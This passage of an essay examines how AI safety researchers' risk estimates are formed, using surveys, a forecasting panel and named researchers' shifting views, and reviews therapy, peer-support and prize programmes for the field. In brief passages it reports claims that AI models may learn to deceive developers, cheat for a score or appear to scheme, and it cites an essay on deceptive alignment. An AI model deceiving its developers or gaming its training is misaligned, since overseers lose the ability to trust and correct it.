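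A person's greatest worry is also different from her risk estimate. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, may still name fake videos as her greatest worry because she is almost certain they will damage elections. She would then be among the 97% who didn't name existential risk. Someone who gives extinction a 0.5% chance may name it because nothing else would be as bad. The two surveys are therefore compatible, but the London result does suggest that most AI researchers are seldom preoccupied with extinction, so the ordinary AI researcher probably has few colleagues who could pass on a fear of it.

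O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for asking researchers the probability of extinction, which they say treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also object that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

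Grace has a good point, because asking researchers for their single greatest worry also hides differences between them. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at zero could give the same answer as one who puts it at 15% but worries more about unemployment. The 2023 survey did show a wide range of opinion, since the mean estimate was more than three times the median. But van Erven is right that an estimate is hard to interpret when we don't know what the respondent was imagining.

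O'Donovan and colleagues found a pattern much like Field's. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who doubted AGI were far more likely to worry about hype. Believing in AGI may lead people to worry about it, or people may come to believe in it through working with colleagues who already worry. But researchers who thought AGI inevitable weren't always more cautious, since they were also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible.

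The London team, citing work in the sociology of science, expected people who build a technology to be less certain about it than people one step away, who know the results but not the difficulties. If that holds for AI safety, close work on the danger should make researchers more hesitant rather than more alarmed. The team think their results support the prediction, but they compared AI researchers with the British public, not with people one step away. The researchers were also more enthusiastic than the public, with about 87% of them thinking the benefits of AI at least matched the risks, compared with 57% of the public.

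### How far apart safety researchers are

Neither survey shows much about people who do this work full-time. In May 2021, a MIRI employee sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%, but one respondent gave 2%. The median was 70% among those who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who said they worked at OpenAI.

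These figures are now old, and the question covered more than extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one possible. Another survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations, found a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the figure. But its list of answers had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The survey also included relatively few people from MIRI.

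If work on AI risk raised everyone's estimate by a similar amount, it could not have produced the gap between MIRI and OpenAI. The gap must come from something that differs between the two, such as whom they hire, what colleagues say to one another or which arguments their staff have studied most. But only five respondents gave MIRI as their employer, so a few different answers could have moved their median a long way.

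In 2017, the survey's organiser estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In the survey four years later, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. He suggested that opinion may have changed in the meantime, but people at an unusually worried organisation can also overestimate how worried everyone else is.

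### Asking the same people nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. That summer, panel members forecast how large AI's impact on society would be in 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They answered the question again in April and May 2026.

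The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of the group stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that.

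A change in who was answering can't explain the rise. If working on AI had caused it, regardless of the evidence, the experts should have moved more than the superforecasters, most of whom do something else for a living. Instead, the superforecasters moved almost twice as far and ended up closer to the experts. This fits learning from evidence better, since both groups saw the same nine months of AI progress and the superforecasters had expected less of it. But the experts' jobs may have affected their judgement years before the panel began, and the superforecasters had also been thinking about AI every month to answer the questions.

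A large impact could be good or bad. In the same round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe come from a single round in May and June 2026, so they can't yet show whether anyone became more worried.

In that round, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. If working on AI made people more worried about all of its risks, the experts should have given the higher figure.

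The catastrophe forecasts will become more useful if the institute repeats them, because panel members gave separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress. Suppose an expert agrees with the medians of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and treats these as the only two possibilities. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 30% to 60%, her overall risk estimate rises from 4.4% to 6.8%. She has learned something about the speed of AI, but her view of how dangerous rapid progress would be hasn't changed. If the 10% itself went up, news about speed could not explain it. She might have learned something alarming about how AI systems behave, or she might simply have become more afraid.

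### Researchers who have stated their views more than once

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, has worked on AI safety since 2017, longer than almost anyone else in the field. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and released in June 2026, he said that AI might plausibly develop catastrophically bad goals and that this was enough to justify his career, but that no argument had persuaded him to expect it. His interviewer, Wiblin, writes that most people in AI safety think such goals are likely unless people make a massive effort to prevent them.

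Shah agreed that developers could easily and accidentally train an AI to deceive them. However, he expected companies to train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most. Such a model would probably learn to cheat for a good score within that week or month, whereas an AI that tried to take over the world would need a much longer-term goal. He had also examined experiments in which models appeared to scheme, and thought some models were playing an incompetent science fiction villain.

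Shah was just as unwilling to take comfort from weak evidence. Today's models mostly do what people ask, but he thought this revealed little about the problems ahead, because he first became worried about AI whose reasoning people could no longer follow or check. Current models are not yet that capable.

Rohin Shah's outlook seems to have been moderate for years. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he partly endorsed the argument that AI will be safe by default and had more faith than MIRI that researchers would fix problems as they came up. In 80,000 Hours' 2023 *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he listed observations that made him a little more optimistic, such as the fact that planes don't crash.

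Shah has thought about catastrophe for years and is not among the most worried people in the field, which suggests that such thinking doesn't always raise people's estimates. But he is only one person, and he works for a company that builds AI, where the pressures towards low estimates may be strong. More worried safety researchers may also be less willing to stay at such companies. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, put the risk of AI killing humanity within 10 years at one in three. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an estimate of more than 10% over the same period from a safety researcher who was leaving Anthropic.

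Some experienced researchers have become more alarmed. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, gave a series of lectures in November 2026 that 80,000 Hours advertised as the moment when one of AI's most careful thinkers "finally sounds the alarm". He argued from recent evidence that AI would improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it took over more AI research. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, within a year, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows development. That forecast is about AI's capabilities, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe could be higher or lower.

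The timing makes learning a natural explanation for Christiano's warning. He had been thinking about the danger for many years, so long exposure alone doesn't easily explain why he would speak out in late 2026. But people may change their minds well before they say so publicly. One person who discussed the 2021 survey noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities of advanced AI arriving soon when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. If a researcher stops doing this, her published estimates will rise even though her beliefs haven't changed.

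Other people's estimates have moved in both directions. Dalrymple's fell to 5%, while Carlsmith's more than doubled after 2021. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a drop from 5% to 1%. Justifying that drop would take evidence about five times as likely if AI turns out safe as if it leads to catastrophe. One of the writer's reasons was that chips and energy might cost too much for AI to keep improving at the same rate, but the writer admitted not having done the calculation. A commenter couldn't see how the reasons listed added up to such a large change, which suggests that moods and general impressions can lower an estimate as well as raise it.

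Shah's reasons are specific enough for other people to check. One was that companies train AI on tasks lasting a month at most. If they start training it on year-long projects, that reason will no longer hold, and he should become more worried unless he has found a new one. If his estimate stays the same and he can't say why, something other than the argument was probably keeping it low.

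## How the field has responded

Most of the help offered in AI safety is for distress. A researcher who can't sleep can look through lists of therapists and coaches, join a peer group or, at some organisations, spend a wellbeing budget. There are far fewer options for someone who suspects that her work has distorted her estimate of the risk. Funders have offered prizes for arguments that might change their minds about AI, and forecasters have recorded people's predictions, but neither was meant to help individual researchers check their own judgement.

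### Therapists and coaches

The main directory of therapists grew out of a 2018 survey in which 30% of 303 effective altruists thought they could benefit from help finding mental health care. MentNav's *2025 Mental Health Navigator Update* (2025) describes the pilot that followed, which offered a public list of recommended resources and a volunteer who looked for care that suited each person's needs, location and insurance. The volunteer service grew into one-to-one advice for anyone who asked. It closed in early 2024 after most of its volunteers moved to new jobs, because the charity couldn't afford the £400 to £500 it cost to recruit and train each new one. Julia Wise, a long-standing supporter of the project, now runs the list of therapists and coaches on a separate website.

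Nobody seems to have measured whether people who use the list feel better afterwards. One writer in the field found neither this list nor a similar one very helpful when looking for a therapist. There is good evidence for therapy itself. An analysis of many earlier reviews found an average benefit for depression of 0.56 standard deviations, or 0.45 in the studies least open to bias. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that therapy, medication and talking to friends and family were the most likely to be rated helpful by people in his survey who had tried them.

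Coaches say help is available but little used. *Every EA should at least try coaching and/or therapy* (2026), written by a coach, counts about 80 coaches and therapists in the effective altruism community. Nearly all offer a free first session, and many charge less to people who can't afford the full fee. But the coach wrote that the people who most needed this help weren't using it. In another discussion, a coach with almost five years' practice reported getting about a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences and taking on fewer than half as clients.

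One coach's few enquiries are weak evidence that people avoid help. The coach admitted to not actively seeking clients, and people can also see therapists outside effective altruism. When Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs peer support groups, opened its programme in 2023, more than 350 people applied despite little advertising.

*Knowing too much alone*, by a coach who admits to a professional interest in the problem, suggests that people want help but can't find anyone who understands the subject. The coach's contacts in AI safety said that when they talked to outsiders about their work, they either spent 20 minutes explaining alignment and timelines or were reassured that somebody must have it under control. With a therapist, the explanation could take up most of a session. The coach therefore wants more helpers who already know the background.

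Such helpers would save time, but a therapist who shares her client's view of AI is less likely to question it. A therapist who knows nothing about AI can't judge the view either, and may make the client feel worse by treating the fear as irrational. Ideally the therapist would know the arguments on both sides and have no stake in the answer, but there can't be many therapists like that.

### Peer groups and the extra working day

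Rethink Wellbeing's main programme teaches cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Groups of five or six meet online for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, led by a trained volunteer under a clinical psychologist's supervision. The programme takes about five hours a week, including exercises, and people pay what they can. Rethink Wellbeing reports that last year's participants had 20 to 30% fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety afterwards and gained about eight working hours a week. In 2026, its operations lead gave a more cautious estimate of the gain, four to eight hours a week.

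All these figures come from Rethink Wellbeing, the charity that runs the programme. Its *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains the 2024 figure of eight extra hours a week. Participants worked 2.7 hours a week more than before and thought they got about 19% more done per hour, which the charity counted as another 5.2 hours. Two thirds of the gain is therefore based on participants' own impression of their productivity.

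Of the 59 people who started, 8 dropped out and 3 didn't complete the later survey, so the results cover only 48. If the other 11 gained nothing, the average gain falls to about 6.4 hours. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. People tend to sign up for help when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better three months later anyway. Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that it left out dropouts and didn't assign people at random, and it has invited outsiders to check its data. It also compares its effects to those of professional therapy, but the best therapy trials subtract the improvement of people who had no therapy, which a before-and-after study can't do.

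The gain may also be smaller for overworked researchers. Participants in 2023 worked an average of 23 hours a week beforehand, and about a third of all past participants were students. Adding five hours is easy at that level, but a researcher who already works 60 hours a week may need to work less.

The programme could still be worthwhile if the true benefit were much smaller. It takes about 40 hours, so a participant who gained one hour a week would get her time back in 40 weeks. She might also value feeling better even if she got no more work done. *Global controlled trial on effects of an online self-help program* describes a trial to find out whether another version works better, or equally well at lower cost. Researchers would also need to follow a group that received no help, to learn how many people would have recovered anyway.

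### What distress costs the field

Some employers give staff a wellbeing budget, though Rethink Wellbeing says many smaller organisations can't afford to. The charity has considered asking employers to offer its programme as a benefit. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety organisations provide such benefits or checked whether their staff feel better as a result. Many of the people under the most pressure about work, such as fellows between placements, have no employer to provide them.

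Funders could fill some of the gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications from individuals and organisations for projects that bring people into the field or support those already there. A therapist network or peer groups could fit that description, although the call doesn't mention mental health and its examples of support are mostly events, career advice and places to work. Coefficient Giving previously funded Rethink Wellbeing under the name Open Philanthropy.

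How much funders should spend depends partly on how much work the field loses to distress. The writer who had trouble finding a therapist used Fable 5, an AI model, to get a rough estimate. The result was a loss of 6 to 7% of the field's output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. The writer only skimmed the model's reasoning but found the estimate plausible and guessed that the real loss was larger. With McAleese's count of 1,100 full-time equivalents, a 6.5% loss is the work of about 70 people.

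The estimate is little more than a guess, because nobody has measured how much AI safety researchers produce when they are distressed and when they are not. The writer also thought the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, to recover one percentage point of output, which is the work of about 11 people. If the field paid $10 million and the benefit lasted a year, each extra year of one person's work would cost about $900,000, so the price makes sense only if the benefit lasts much longer.

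One commenter objected that stress and motivation have the same cause, the belief that the stakes are enormous. A researcher might work 50 hours a week out of fear and lose a tenth of her effectiveness to exhaustion. She would still do the equivalent of 45 good hours, more than if she were calm and worked 40. Support that relieved only her exhaustion would increase her output, but support that also removed her motivation would reduce it. The commenter still favoured most of the proposed remedies and only wanted people to see why they were difficult.

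### Greenberg's advice on living with the fear

Greenberg thinks researchers can keep the motivation without most of the fear. He has a stake in the subject, since the podcast came out on the same day as *The 12 Levers*, a self-help book he co-wrote. The book draws on established therapies, but Rodriguez said neither she nor Greenberg was an expert on how mental health and existential risk intersect.

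He begins with a standard exercise from CBT. A patient is anxious because a friend hasn't replied to a text, and the therapist helps her identify the thought behind the anxiety, perhaps that the friend no longer likes her. They go through the evidence for and against that thought. Patients often feel better afterwards and think more realistically.

Greenberg expects this exercise to fail with people who fear an AI catastrophe. The patient with the silent friend has probably never examined her thought, so she may quickly notice that the friend is often slow to reply. But a safety researcher has usually spent years studying the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. If a therapist asks her to consider the evidence, she will say she already has, and she may feel that the therapist isn't taking her seriously.

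Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for a short burst of drastic action, and that nobody can stay in that state for years without harm. An athlete who cared only about winning at the Olympics would still rest, because training at full effort every day leads to injury. Rodriguez says constant fear damages judgement as well as health and rest.

People often resist this advice because they think their fear matches the size of the danger. Greenberg asks them to imagine a magic dial that controls how strongly they feel each emotion, and to decide where they would set it for fear. The thought experiment comes from the psychologist David Burns, who helped to popularise CBT. Burns had noticed that patients sometimes resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to remove a feeling completely. The dial lets them keep as much of the feeling as they find useful. Rodriguez had just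 said that great fear seemed to her the correct response to the truth. When she imagined the dial, she immediately wanted to turn her fear far down, though not to zero, and she could do this without deciding that the danger was any smaller.

Greenberg also recommends acceptance, which he distinguishes from giving up. He describes a patient who will probably die within a year but can slightly improve her chances with treatment. If she denies the danger, she may skip the treatment, and the thought of death will keep coming back. If she accepts that she may well die, she can stop fighting the thought and put her effort into the treatment.

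In his view, acceptance works by changing what a person compares her situation with. A bank balance of $7,000 upsets someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam, but delights someone who had $4,000 and received a $3,000 windfall. A researcher who still compares her life with a future she once took for granted will feel the loss every time she reads the news. She will suffer less once she stops expecting that future, and she can still try to bring it about.

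For news, he suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. A friend of his is terrified of flying and flies often, but only after checking that the weather is perfect. The friend never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe for people who check the weather. Similarly, someone who reads every post about AI may come to feel that constant checking keeps her safe.

### Whether calm corrects a mistaken estimate

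Most of this advice takes the researcher's risk estimate for granted. That is reasonable if the estimate is sound, but a researcher can think about the evidence for years and still weigh it badly. If she says 30% when her evidence supports 10%, she can follow the advice and accept the future she expects, and she will still say 30%. A doctor can base a dying patient's prognosis on what happened to earlier patients, but the researcher may be accepting a prognosis that nobody has checked.

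Calming a worried researcher could lower her estimate of the risk if fear was inflating it. If the estimate came from her colleagues or from counting the same evidence twice, calm alone probably wouldn't change it. Greenberg's advice about news might help with the double counting, because she would read fewer reports of the same event. But if her trusted sources are all run by people as worried as she is, her view may become more one-sided.

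Some of his advice does concern belief. He told listeners to hold their views on these topics a little lightly, because very intelligent people who have studied the topics just as much disagree. He also recommended *The Scout Mindset*, in which Julia Galef distinguishes trying to find out what is true from trying to win. He passed on his respondents' advice to keep friends outside the community. On visits to the Bay Area, he had been shocked that people talked about AI in every conversation, even at parties. He recommended outside friends mainly as a rest from work, but they could also help a researcher notice assumptions that other people don't share.

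The peer groups might reinforce shared beliefs while relieving distress. In 2024, one in five participants said that Rethink Wellbeing's programme had made them more committed to effective altruism, and none said it had made them less committed. This may be because people who feel better have more energy for their work, and commitment to a movement doesn't show how high someone thinks the risk is. Still, groups that admit only people already involved in altruistic work may include few sceptics.

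Rethink Wellbeing could easily find out whether its programme affects people's estimates of the risk. Participants already fill in a 30-minute survey before they start and three more times over 16 weeks, and the charity could add one question asking how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If it also asked applicants on a waiting list, it could separate the programme's effect from that of the news.

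### Prizes for changing funders' minds

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. It published the estimates it wanted people to challenge, including a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humans would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. An entrant could win $500,000 by moving that figure below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million by moving it below 3% or above 75%.

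The contest's rules, if anything, favoured sceptics. To lower a consistent reasoner's estimate of the risk from 15% to 3%, an entrant needed evidence about 6 times as likely if AI turns out safe as if it leads to catastrophe. Raising the estimate to 75% took evidence 17 times as likely if AI leads to catastrophe as if it turns out safe. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the contest ended before anyone could win.

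Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, offering $225,000 for six essays. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees rewarded essays that informed their thinking, so an essay could win without changing anyone's estimate.

Most of the winners argued for later AGI or lower risk. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish reasoned that people who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, which should push up interest rates. Rates were low, so investors apparently didn't expect either outcome. David Wheaton argued that a model trained by default methods had less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned, that is, of behaving well in training so that it could pursue other goals later.

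The contest partly addressed Sempere's complaint that nobody was paid to find arguments against the danger. It showed that sceptics would write careful essays for money and that a funder worried about the danger would reward them. But a contest essay takes little work compared with the years that safety researchers spend on the other side.

The contest was a poor test of bias in the judges. Open Philanthropy said it didn't endorse every conclusion it rewarded, which was fair, since an argument can be useful without being persuasive. But a biased judge could also praise a sceptical essay for its clarity, find it unconvincing and feel open-minded. A future contest could ask outsiders with no settled view to give estimates before and after reading the same essays. If the outsiders changed their estimates much more than the judges did, the judges would have to explain why, since they might know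 of a good reply or be defending their position.

### Outside critics and old friends

Coefficient Giving's current call also invites applications for debates and for events that bring together people with different views of AI. Its examples include a conference for researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, and a documentary with thoughtful cases for and against the possibility of scheming AI. Such events could restore some of what AI safety may have lost, according to Transformer, by building its own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. But these are only examples of what the funder might support, and a debate can leave each side more attached to its position.

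A commenter from another safety-critical industry described a more routine way to meet outsiders. People working on similar problems at different companies met regularly to compare their experiences and interpretations. The groups existed to solve technical problems, but the commenter later realised that they had also made the work feel less lonely. A similar group in AI safety might relieve distress and help researchers find out when another team interprets the same result differently. The group would check their judgement better if some members came from outside the field.

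Others want people to hear from critics before they join. One person left a job they loved, working with children, after effective altruists convinced them it did too little good. They were then miserable and unproductive for years, and couldn't successfully return to their old career. They wanted introductory courses to let a successful person with an ordinary job argue against such a move before anyone argued for it. That might prevent some unhappy career changes, and it would give newcomers practice in weighing objections to the community's beliefs.

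Forecasting projects come closer to testing judgement. In the adversarial collaboration, worried and sceptical participants stated what would change their minds, and the longitudinal panel records its members' predictions. But the published results mostly compare groups. A panel member could compare her own forecasts with what happened to see whether she tends to expect too much or too little of AI over a few years. This would be much less useful for checking her estimate of extinction risk, since accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk.

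In the summer of 2026, an organiser sought volunteers for a project that would interview people in AI safety about their relationships. The organiser also plans to interview, where possible, the relatives, old friends and former colleagues who knew them before they entered the field. The organiser had spent most of that summer at Constellation and noticed that being there had changed which career choices seemed reasonable. A colleague had picked up so many gestures and speech habits from people in the field that someone could tell who had influenced him.

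Old friends may notice changes that a researcher can't see in herself. For example, they may remember that she used to enjoy arguing against the idea of AI catastrophe, and notice that she now gets angry when anyone else does. But they can't easily tell whether she changed because of good evidence, and they may mistake an unfamiliar belief for a distorted one. The organiser expects to interview only about twenty friends, and the main product will be a guide to handling these friendships. The interviews would reveal more about judgement if each researcher also wrote down what she believed before she joined the field and why she changed her mind, and her friends described the same change without seeing what she wrote.
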